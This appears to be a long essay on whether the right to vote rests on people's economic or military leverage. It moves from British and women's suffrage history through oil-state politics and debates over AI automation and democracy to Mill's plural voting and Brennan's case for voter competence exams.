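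British cities needed clean water. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832, and it could spread from poor districts to rich ones. According to Lizzeri and Persico, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and better roads. But welfare spending fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. That is surprising if the rich gave the poor the vote as a promise of redistribution.

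Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that large numbers of workers could not vote until 1867, and that taxes rose from about 8% of national product that year to nearly 19% by 1927. The two accounts are also compatible, because Lizzeri and Persico accept that the possibility of violence helped bring about reform and doubt only that the threat was serious enough to do so by itself.

Their account has a different implication for an automated economy, because new voters help the elite by being too numerous to bribe, and that doesn't depend on their having jobs. But automation could make bribery easier, because the owners of the machines would be very rich and most voters would be poor.

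### Comparisons between countries

Britain may not be typical, since its elite may have been unusually afraid of revolution or unusually interested in sanitation. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) compared the rival explanations using worldwide data from the beginning of representative government. He concluded that governments mostly extended the vote to the poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats. Statements by the politicians involved supported the statistics. Votes for women seemed to depend more on parties' electoral calculations.

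Przeworski is cautious about evidence from later taxes and spending, because a change that follows a reform need not result from it. He also questions the German example. Germany introduced broad male suffrage when it unified, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that the vote had little effect there. They point out that landlords controlled voting in the countryside and that parliament could not appoint ministers. The economic historian Peter Lindert adds that the German insurance programmes of the time redistributed very little money. Germany is therefore weak evidence for the claim that a well-organised working class gets transfers instead of the vote.

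Unrest within a country is hard to use as evidence, because the same crisis might cause both riots and reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked instead at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which can alarm a government even if its own citizens are quiet. Their data on Europe from 1820 to 1938 supported the view that fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote.

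### Soldiers and useful citizens

Some constitutions did treat the vote as something to earn. Przeworski cites the French constitution of 1795, under which a man qualified by paying a direct tax or having fought in at least one military campaign. Costa Rica once required citizens to have a useful profession or a known means of support. Peru accepted men who worked in a "useful industry", but not servants or day labourers. The Peruvian rule was a poor measure of usefulness, since it excluded people who did much of the country's work. It is closer to Petty's view that a man who depends on a master cannot vote freely.

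Mass conscription made the argument from service apply to many more men. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni propose that rulers share power to make citizens fight harder, because men defend a state more willingly when they have a stake in it. If so, governments would widen the vote before mobilising their armies. Przeworski tested this using both the current size of the army and its growth in the following year, and found that neither affected whether governments widened the vote.

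War may still have mattered. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that it triggered reform, and Przeworski found that governments were much more likely to lower the voting age after wars, though less likely before them. This could reflect gratitude to soldiers, but war also gives people leverage. In Germany in 1918, for example, army units were in revolt and the economy was collapsing when the old elite gave way to democracy.

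The end of conscription offers a rough test of whether the vote depended on military service. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 nine years later. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. But these citizens still worked and paid taxes, so they are limited evidence of what would happen to people with no leverage at all.

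### Women in New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain

Women's suffrage is the hardest case to explain as a reward for what people contributed or as a response to the threat of revolution. Women had always worked, and for most of history their work had not won them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson do not claim their model explains women's suffrage. Giving women the vote would not redistribute much from rich to poor, and they think changing attitudes to women were mostly responsible in Britain. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they did not pose a serious threat of revolution.

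Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, found that 44% of the countries that enfranchised women did so gradually, after some men already had the vote. In 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the change. Another 15% enfranchised all citizens together, and the remaining 14% followed a mixed path, often when democracy returned. In the gradual cases, politicians tended to support reform if they faced real competition and expected women to vote for their party.

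DuBois, in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, objects to the common phrase that governments "granted" women the vote, because a women's movement had nearly always demanded it first. Politicians' calculations may explain when those demands succeeded.

In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote. Nearly 32,000 women had signed a petition for it that year. The country was not on the edge of revolution, and it had not just fought a war that depended on women's labour. The bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18, after two opponents of women's suffrage changed sides to embarrass the premier, Richard Seddon. Without a strong movement there would have been no bill, but the two who changed sides were hardly rewarding women for their work.

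In Switzerland, male voters had to approve women's suffrage in a referendum. They rejected it by about two to one in 1959 and accepted it by about two to one in 1971. Women's productivity had not risen vastly in those twelve years. Women also had no duty of military service, which some opponents regarded as the basis of a man's political rights. The men who voted yes were roughly halving their own share of the electorate, and women could not have forced them to do it. A change in attitudes is a more plausible explanation than a change in women's leverage.

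Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 looks more like a reward for wartime service. H. H. Asquith, who had opposed women's suffrage as prime minister, told the Commons in 1917 that women had worked out their own salvation during the war. The Act also based men's voting rights partly on service. Most men could vote at 21, but those who had served in the war could vote at 19, and many conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years.

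The rules for women were not based on war service. A woman had to be at least 30, and she usually also had to meet a property qualification or be married to a man who did. Many munitions workers were too young, while an older woman could qualify through her husband without having done any war work. Parliament set the higher age largely to keep women from outnumbering men among the voters. Women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, ten years after the war ended.

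Someone who thinks that contribution earns a vote can still reasonably criticise the Act of 1918, and say that Parliament wronged the young munitions workers by taking their labour and refusing them the vote. But this criticism uses contribution as a standard for judging Parliament, and does not explain what Parliament did.

### Whether the right ends when the leverage does

Suppose, despite these cases, that leverage did win the vote. One could then argue that the right should end when the leverage does. On this view, the rich agreed to share power in return for labour and peace, and such an agreement lasts only while each side has something to offer, just as an employer need not keep paying for work that nobody does any more. If machines did the work and kept order, the rich could say that they were no longer getting anything in return. They could also say that they had agreed only under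 threat, and that such promises are not usually binding.

Whether a threat is extortion depends on who had a right to what beforehand. A robber who takes my wallet at gunpoint has no right to keep it, but if I use a gun to get it back, he has no claim to it once I put the gun away. Likewise, the rich can complain of extortion only if the poor had no claim to a share of power before they threatened revolt. The threat of revolt explains how the poor got the vote, but not whether they already had a right to it.

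The general reply is that what causes people to recognise a right may differ from what justifies it. Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation in 1863 as a "fit and necessary war measure". Freeing slaves in the rebel states would deprive the Confederacy of labour and help the Union recruit soldiers. That military reason ended when the Confederacy surrendered, but enslaved people had a right to freedom both before Lincoln needed their help and after the war.

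It would also be strange if leverage itself justified the right to vote. Farm labourers would have had no such right in 1832, when they were too weak to win the vote, but would have acquired it by 1884. Parliament could never have wronged anyone by refusing them the vote, because anyone it could successfully refuse would have lacked the leverage to deserve it. Nearly everyone who campaigned for the vote thought they were entitled to it before they won it, and they would all have been mistaken.

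A subtler argument is that we may believe in the right because people with leverage forced elites to accept universal suffrage, and later generations grew up thinking it was just. If we would believe this whether or not it was true, our belief is poor evidence for it. This is a fair reason to look for an independent argument for the right. But the same doubt applies equally to the old belief that the rich were entitled to rule, since they also had the power to make their position seem normal. The Swiss referendum also suggests that people can come to accept a claim even when the claimants have little power over them.

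The distinction between cause and justification shows that a right can survive the loss of leverage, but not that people have the right in the first place. Sometimes the same fact is both cause and justification. For example, a plumber's repair is both why the customer pays her and why he owes her the money. Under the argument from contribution, the vote is a debt of this kind, so automation could weaken people's claim to it even if the argument from leverage fails.

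Having the right would also not be enough to protect it. French men won universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million of them, as Acemoglu and Robinson note. Their claim to the vote was as good as it had been two years earlier, but they had much less power to insist on it. Louis Napoleon restored universal male suffrage when he seized power in December 1851, because he wanted voters to approve his coup in a plebiscite. His officials managed the elections that followed. A ruler with automated police and soldiers might not need even that much public support, so people who lost the vote might never get it back.

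## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens' labour

Some governments, called rentier states, need little of their citizens' work because they live mainly on resource income rather than on taxing that work. The best-known examples sell oil. If rulers share power because they need people's labour and taxes, oil states should be less democratic than other countries. Several writers think AI could put every government in the position of an oil state, so it matters whether oil states are in fact less democratic.

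### How oil money frees a ruler

A government that depends on taxes has a reason to bargain with taxpayers, because they can hide their income, work less or move their money abroad. Oil takes relatively few workers to extract, and much of the money comes from foreign buyers. When a ruler can rely on that money instead of taxes, people have fewer chances to ask for something in return for paying.

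A ruler can also use the money to buy people's acceptance with public jobs, cheap fuel, free hospitals and no income tax. People who live comfortably may not want to risk a protest. If some protest anyway, the ruler can use the same money to pay the police.

Oil also weakens a government's financial case for education. Suppose it costs $100 to teach a child something that raises her lifetime earnings by $500. A government that taxes earnings at 30% gets back $150, but an oil state that does not tax earnings gets back nothing. It may still build schools because it cares about children or wants their parents' support.

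### Whether oil prevents democracy

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic it was five years later, allowing for income and other differences. Countries that exported more oil were less democratic, and this also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: low taxes and patronage, repression, and the failure of oil wealth to move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to produce pressure for democracy.

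A third factor might make a country both undemocratic and dependent on oil. Bad government, for example, may keep other industries from developing, which makes oil a large share of a small economy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They tested whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and whether they did worse than resource-poor countries in the same region. They found no such effect over the long run, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy. Venezuela, for instance, had exported oil for decades before it established a lasting democracy in 1958.

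In *The Big Oil Change*, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected to the assumption that oil had affected politics in the same way for two centuries. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and collected far more of the money. Andersen and Ross accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the earlier period, but found that since about 1980 oil wealth had made dictatorships markedly less likely to become democracies.

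Andersen and Ross had a good independent reason to divide the period at the 1970s, which matters because researchers who can choose the dividing point can usually find some pattern. But their finding gives only limited support to fears about AI. Dictatorships that stay dictatorships are weak evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse. And if oil does political harm mainly when the government controls the profits, the finding may apply less to AI, because private companies now receive most of the profits from it.

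### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf monarchies

Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969. It put much of the oil money into a national fund and limited how much the government could spend each year. According to *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, the fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and oil supplies about 30% of state revenue. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government still depends on their labour.

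Alaska is harder for the rentier theory to explain. It abolished its income tax in 1980, has no state sales tax, and since 1982 has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund. Yet its elections remain competitive, and voters care a great deal about the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it in full. But Alaskans also pay federal taxes, have federal constitutional protections, and can move to another state.

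The ruling families of the Gulf monarchies were already in power when the oil money arrived, and the money gave them the means to stay in power. Their governments still need workers, but in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. These foreigners cannot vote and have almost no prospect of citizenship, so supplying a country's labour does not reliably bring political standing.

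The clearest difference among oil states is who controlled the government before it became rich. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the harm. Already being a democracy doesn't guarantee protection, since Venezuela's democracy lasted four decades before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled it with the help of oil money. Still, this evidence is moderately reassuring for countries that are democratic before AI makes their governments rich.

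### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that advanced AI would resemble oil more than the steam engine. It takes enormous capital to build, a few companies and states will probably control it, and its owners can earn money without employing many people. They use the term "intelligence curse" for powerful organisations losing their incentive to invest in people once AI can do the work.

In their account, a powerful organisation looks after ordinary people because they make it money and because they can affect whether it stays in power. AI would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government with no financial need for educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools. Companies that sell to ordinary people would shrink as their customers lost their incomes, while those that sell land, energy and computing power to one another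 could prosper.

Drago and Laine would take a large shift in government revenue towards taxes on AI companies as a sign that the curse was taking hold. They report that corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The United States is a long way from such a shift. According to Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism*, income and payroll taxes together supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2023.

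A government that does not need its citizens' labour may still treat them well. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Oman built public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the early 1970s. This fits the bargaining model of the franchise, although Omanis gained hospitals rather than control of the government.

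Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would protect people from rulers with advanced AI. A ruler who has bought people off can later return to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. They also think AI would be worse than oil because it will not run out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries before demand for oil falls, but a state that relied on income from AI would have no such need.

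*The Intelligence Curse* also cites work by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons as evidence that economic incentives shape societies in the long run. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was easier to obtain, so states could arm much larger forces, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such pressures, but they expect competition between states to wear that resistance down.

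Drago and Laine seem too quick to predict that a democracy would cut public spending on people who no longer produce anything, since they count votes among the reasons governments care about people. A government that had stopped needing its citizens' taxes could still lose the next election. They partly accept this, since they regard democracy as probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their prediction therefore depends on whether elections would still control the government.

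### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how elections might lose their control over governments without anyone abolishing them. It argues that societies serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because societies need people to function. Replacing people with AI would weaken both kinds of influence, even without a coup or a power-seeking AI system.

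People earn money by working, and they influence what companies produce by choosing what to buy. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would no longer get this influence from wages. They might still be rich by today's standards if they owned shares or received public money. But companies could increasingly cater to other companies and their AI systems, and people might eventually struggle to afford land and energy.

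Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need people to spread them. A belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, so an ideology could flourish while harming almost everyone. AI companions and personalised propaganda could also change what people want before they vote.

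The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If it needed them less, citizens might still vote while politicians relied on AI systems for advice and to draft and carry out laws. Voters would find it harder to understand what the government was doing, and protest would be less effective if AI systems could predict and prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can spread harm as easily as it can correct it. People usually hope for correction, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but the paper cites tobacco companies, which used their profits to shape both public opinion and policy. AI companies could use their wealth to persuade the public and lobby for looser rules, replace more workers under those rules, and become richer still. Taxing AI companies to support everyone who had lost work might create a new danger, because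 citizens would have an income but would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

This account explains well why people who had already lost much of their influence might lose more. It is less convincing about how the loss would start, because a democratic government could restrain AI companies before they became so powerful. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country which held back might fall behind its rivals, and that its officials would have their own reasons to use AI. They also admit that nobody has seen a society that does not rely on human work and thought. Rentier states are one of their few real examples, so the dispute about oil and democracy matters to their argument. That argument is mostly about what will happen to human influence, which they want to preserve, although some writers would welcome losing part of it.

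### What Amodei and Autor said

Butterick opens a discussion of democracy with a remark he attributes only to "a certain AI CEO". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made it in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. Amodei said that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". He added that things become "kind of scary" without that leverage.

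Amodei was explaining why he feared that AI might leave many people unable to contribute. In the same interview he said that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. There had been no such rise in American unemployment by late 2026, though most of that period remained. Amodei offered no evidence for his claim about democracy, and research on oil states only partly supports it. His claim was about what keeps power balanced, and he did not say that people who produce nothing deserve no say.

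In an interview for Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) dates to early that year, the economist David Autor said that a person's legitimacy as a citizen, especially in the United States, is "very much tied to what they economically contribute". Working people contribute to the common pot and claim from it. He worried that if all the money came from a couple of companies, their owners might ask what right everyone else had to any of it. He made a similar point on the Pitchfork Economics podcast episode *AI Won't Decide the Future of Work—We Will*, saying that democracy works badly unless most people see themselves as stakeholders and others see them as productive.

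Amodei worries that people without work could not make the powerful listen, while Autor worries that the powerful, and perhaps everyone else, would no longer think they had to listen. Autor's concern is closer to the argument from contribution, but he too was describing how people see one another. Americans might be wrong to respect only those who work, just as Victorian Parliaments might have been wrong to take the vote from paupers.

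In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found that the effect of automation depended on which tasks it removed. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, whose wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. It took over the harder tasks of inventory clerks, whose wages fell 13% while their numbers rose 175%. Autor and Thompson treat the end of scarce human labour as one scenario among others, and name democratic stability as one of the three great challenges it would bring.

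### Pensioners who vote

Retired people do little paid work but have a lot of political influence. According to the Census Bureau, about 75% of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Social Security and Medicare, which mostly benefit older people, make up about a third of federal spending. Britain's "triple lock" policy raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%.

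Votes can give leverage to people who have no labour to withhold. In 2024 Britain's new Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners, who could not strike and were not expected to riot. The cut was very unpopular, Labour did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the payment to most of those who had lost it. Children also depend on others' work but cannot vote, and Autor complains that the United States invests too little in them.

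Pensioners have advantages that a permanently jobless population would lack. As Autor points out, Americans think that retired people have earned their support. Many pensioners own homes, and younger workers have a selfish reason to protect the pensions they hope to draw. But people without work would be a majority in a fully automated economy, so they would need less sympathy from other voters.

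Autor asks whether Americans who shared the profits of AI among themselves would also support people in Kenya and India whose work had lost its value. People in those countries cannot vote out an American government. If they also lost their economic leverage, they would have to rely mainly on its generosity or on whatever power their own governments had.

The example of pensioners has a more serious limit, because their votes have force partly through working people who enforce them. Elections give people power only if the losers leave office and officials obey the winners. A president who ignored the result would need soldiers, police and civil servants to go along with him, and they could refuse.

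### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even oil states need some of their people. The Shah of Iran had a huge oil income and a powerful army, but oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and had stopped exports by the end of the year. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. The revolution showed that mass protests and strikes could bring down a very rich ruler once his army would no longer fight for him, although it did not make Iran a liberal democracy.

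Some rulers have tried to reduce this risk by hiring foreigners. Bahrain has recruited many of its police abroad, perhaps because foreigners are less likely to sympathise with local protesters. But foreign police still want pay and may refuse to die for their employer. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could reduce the risk further, because machines could do the surveillance and the fighting. A ruler would then need to worry less about angering the security forces, and no individual officer could decide not to shoot.

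The most important difference between AI and oil is that AI might replace soldiers and officials, while oil money only let rulers pay them without taxing the public. If AI could replace them, the good record of democracies that found oil would be less reassuring, because those democracies were partly protected by their governments' need for soldiers and officials. People would still have to build, repair and direct the machines for some time, and they could refuse to help. But they would be far fewer than an army, and a government could watch them more closely.

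### Taxes, capital and work

Several proposals would pay people from the profits of AI. Amodei suggested a "token tax" to Axios, under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a version in *Position* that governments would charge on final sales, so that a country could collect the tax when its residents used a model hosted abroad. Cloud computing companies would check how many tokens the AI companies had processed. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so. They exaggerate the danger, though, by saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality.

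A token tax could support people whether or not they worked, so it does not assume that they must earn their standing. But it would give the government a large income that did not come from its citizens' work, which is the condition rentier theory warns about. If Andersen and Ross are right, a government that collected AI profits could be more dangerous than one that left the profits with companies. Paying the money into a fund with strict legal limits, as Norway does with its oil revenue, would reduce this risk.

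Autor prefers to give everyone some capital at birth, which he calls universal basic wealth. If wages fell while profits rose, people would own part of what had become more valuable. They would not have to earn their standing this way either, since newborns have done nothing to earn the capital. Autor adds that people would have voting rights over how capital is used. Those rights could usefully supplement political votes, but if they replaced them, a person who sold her shares would lose her say, much as Ireton's property test would have excluded a man who sold his land. Owning shares also may not preserve influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

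Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically necessary by building technology that makes them more productive. Autor similarly wants AI tools that let nurses do work now reserved for doctors, and insurance that covers half the lost wages of people forced into worse-paid jobs. Where such tools make people more useful, they are worth having for ordinary economic reasons. But if machines did everything better and more cheaply, a country could keep people necessary only by giving up some output, and companies and rival countries would have a reason not to do the same.

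The reason given for this last proposal determines whether it assumes that people must earn their standing. Drago and Laine can argue, without assuming this, that governments find useful people harder to ignore. Autor's worry about legitimacy comes closer to the assumption, because people would need work for their neighbours to see them as full citizens. Anyone who thinks that the unemployed already have an equal claim to a say should also try to change the neighbours' minds. Otherwise, a policy meant to protect people's standing could reinforce the idea that those who cannot work deserve less of it.

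### When a ruler suspends parliament

In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the country's elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Oil supplies most of the government's revenue, which helps to explain how he could govern without a parliament's consent to taxes. Kuwaitis' right to a parliament presumably does not depend on the government's need for their taxes, because it would be odd for that right to weaken whenever the oil price rose.

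The same is true of the arguments about AI. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not trying to settle whether today's institutions are ethical or just. Like Drago and Laine, and Amodei, they are predicting what may happen to people's power once others no longer need their work. If they are right, people could lose the power to govern themselves but would still have as good a claim to it as before. The prediction gives people a practical reason to strengthen legal protection for that claim while their governments still need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

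## Mill on rule by the more competent, at home and in the colonies

A government that needs its people's taxes and soldiers may still think it could do without their judgement. John Stuart Mill wanted most adults to have a vote, but he thought some people's judgement was worth more than others', so he proposed in *Considerations on Representative Government* that educated people get several votes each. In the same book he defended British rule over India, where Indians had no vote. He had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf until 1858.

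### Why Mill wanted everyone to vote

Mill thought taking part in politics educates people. A labourer who does the same task every day meets few new ideas at work, but political discussion can teach him that distant events affect his own life, and acting with others can teach him to care about them. Candidates have no reason to explain anything to people who cannot vote. Mill compared such people to the audience in a courtroom, who hear the case but need not reach a verdict. Holding public office, which Mill called a "school of public spirit", teaches even more because it obliges a person to weigh interests other than his own.

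Mill also thought that even well-meaning rulers neglect people without votes, because they are busy with the people they cannot ignore. He regarded exclusion as an injustice in itself. He argued that someone who has to pay taxes and obey the law, and may have to fight, is entitled to have his opinion "counted at its worth", and that a civilised nation should have "no pariahs".

Mill still allowed some exclusions. Besides people on parish relief, he would have refused the vote to anyone who paid no tax or who could not copy out a sentence and do a simple sum. He would have liked to test history and geography too, but he expected officials to cheat. He thought it better to give everyone the vote, or even no one, than to let an official choose who got it.

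### Extra votes for the educated

Mill argued that when two people share a business and disagree about how to run it, it makes no sense to count their opinions equally if one of them knows more. One of them must give way, he reasoned, and it should be the one with the worse judgement. He applied this only to shared concerns. In a matter that affects one person alone, that person may follow his own opinion, "however much wiser the other may be than himself". Government is a shared concern, but the less educated need not give way completely in an election, because their opinions can be given less weight rather than none.

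Nobody can reliably rank individuals by wisdom, so Mill proposed rough signs of it, such as a degree, membership of a profession or a few years' success in a skilled occupation. In an 1859 pamphlet he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor. He disliked giving extra votes for wealth, because getting rich depends too much on luck. He wanted anyone, however poor, to be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

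Mill also insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else, because they would then pass laws in their own interest. Even within this limit, the educated can win with little support from others. Suppose a town has 900 labourers with one vote each and 100 graduates with eight each. The graduates' 800 votes cannot beat the labourers' 900, so the town respects the limit. But if the graduates vote together, they need only 51 labourers to join them for a majority of the 1,700 votes, while the labourers need 851 of their 900 to defeat them.

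Mill thought equal voting was wrong in principle because it teaches citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge, whereas many people who want to limit the power of the uneducated see doing so as a regrettable precaution. He wrote that having no voice at all is an insult but having an unequal vote is not, since only a fool resents that some people's opinions deserve more weight than his. This is true of some subjects. Airline passengers, for example, do not resent the pilot's authority over the flight. But Mill's list of people likely to be wiser included bankers and employers. A labourer would not be a fool to doubt that his employer was the better judge of a law on strikes, because the employer might know more about the trade but also have more to gain from a bad law.

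Britain gave university graduates and some business owners a second vote until 1948, and from 1893 Belgium gave men with enough property or education up to three votes. Both countries gave up the practice, which shows that it became hard to defend in public, but not that it led to worse laws.

### Brennan on incompetent voters

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the harm that bad voters can do to other people, rather than from what wise voters deserve. He describes one jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway, a second that convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. In each case the defendant can object to the way the jury decided, even if he is guilty. His objection would stand even if the same jury had judged its other cases well.

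Brennan derives a competence principle from this. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the people deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Governments do all these things, and voters choose governments. If a majority picks a president at random, or because he is white, it treats the minority and the country's children much as the jury treated the defendant. Brennan concludes that universal suffrage is unjust. He suggests that people should have to pass an exam to vote, much as they do to drive, with questions on basic social science and the candidates.

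Brennan rejects the argument that an electorate of mostly ignorant voters can decide well because their mistakes cancel out and the informed minority settles the result. He answers that voters' mistakes about economics tend to point in the same direction. He also rejects the objection that a single vote is too weak to harm anyone, replying that a vote authorises a person, together with all other voters, to make decisions for others. If a vote gave no power, taking it away would not disempower anybody.

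The comparison with juries is also weaker because jurors go home after the trial, while voters have to live under the government they choose and are subject to one another's votes. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, calls this symmetrical subjection, meaning that nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. He does not claim that it frees people from one another's rule, since a voter who loses must still obey. But under Brennan's exam, those who failed would live under laws that only those who passed could help to make. Estlund's other examples of one-sided subjection include a colony in which officials from the ruling country have extra power.

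### Why knowing better does not make anyone boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund divided the usual case for epistocracy into three claims. The truth tenet is that some political questions have correct answers. The knowledge tenet is that some citizens know more of those answers than others. The authority tenet is that their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the others. Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third as the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know what a client should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force the client to eat it.

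Brennan agrees that the authority tenet is false, but denies that he needs it. In a draft chapter of *Against Democracy*, which appears in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, he relies on what he calls an anti-authority tenet, which holds that if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies denying them power over others or giving them less of it. He therefore only has to show that incompetent people should not be bosses, without showing that experts should be.

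This is a good but incomplete answer. A passenger can take the keys from a drunk driver without claiming any right to drive the car, but somebody still has to drive it. If an exam removed two-thirds of the electorate, the remaining third would rule everyone, and they would need some justification besides the faults of the people they had replaced. Brennan leaves open what that justification would be.

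Estlund's second objection is that authority over people needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He does not specify which views are qualified, but they are roughly the reasonable ones. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan himself gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever and reasonable sister. Sally might vote well but fail the exam. Another voter might know no economics but see correctly that one candidate threatens civil liberties, which could matter more in that election.

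Estlund also worries that the people who pass an exam, or whom Mill would give extra votes, might share a hidden prejudice that does more harm than their knowledge does good. From 1890 Mississippi required voters to be able to read or interpret a passage of the state constitution, and white officials used the rule to keep Black citizens from voting. But even an honest test would have favoured white people, because the state gave Black children much worse schools. Such a test could have selected voters who knew more about the constitution and were also more likely to support segregation. Estlund thinks his objection holds without proof that a modern exam would do the same, as long as a reasonable person could suspect it and nobody could show the suspicion to be groundless.

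Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that an exam would be unjust for these reasons, but replies that the voting age is unjust in the same way. People can reasonably object to any particular age, some seventeen-year-olds are better judges than many adults, and adult voters might have their own biases, such as a willingness to leave large debts to the young. Most people regard this as a small injustice, whereas enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries would be a serious one. Brennan thinks the exam resembles the voting age and universal suffrage resembles the incompetent juries, so if we must choose between the exam and universal suffrage, we should choose the exam.

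The comparison with a voting age makes the exam look fairer than it is, because a voting age excludes everyone for the same number of years, while an exam could exclude the same people for life. Brennan says that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort, but someone who had gone to a bad school or worked two jobs would need much more. He adds that if members of an oppressed minority failed more often, the injustice would lie in their earlier treatment, just as a shortage of surgeons from that minority would not make it unjust to require medical degrees. But surgeons do not decide who gets into medical school, while voters who passed the exam would decide how much to spend on other people's schools.

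Brennan admits that nobody knows whether such exams would improve government, because parties and interest groups would try to control them. He recommends trying one first in a single American state, perhaps New Hampshire. He has also proposed a milder system, in which everyone would vote on what a competency exam should test, and those who passed could join a council with the power to veto laws. In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) objects that good decisions have to be both well informed and impartial. Rulers who answer to everyone have more reason to be impartial than a council that the public cannot dismiss. But Vandamme concedes that taking the vote from one person, or very few, might not make decisions any worse, so his argument supports keeping the vote for the people as a whole more strongly than for any one citizen.

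### Despotism for the improvement of India

Mill thought that a difference in competence could justify much more in the colonies than extra votes. He held that Britain's larger possessions with European settlers, such as Canada and Australia, were ready for representative government and should have almost complete control of their own affairs, but that others, such as India, were not ready. He argued that "a vigorous despotism" was the best way to teach some societies what they needed to learn before they could advance, and that a more civilised nation could supply good despots more reliably than a local dynasty. He called rulers who did not even try to improve their subjects "selfish usurpers".

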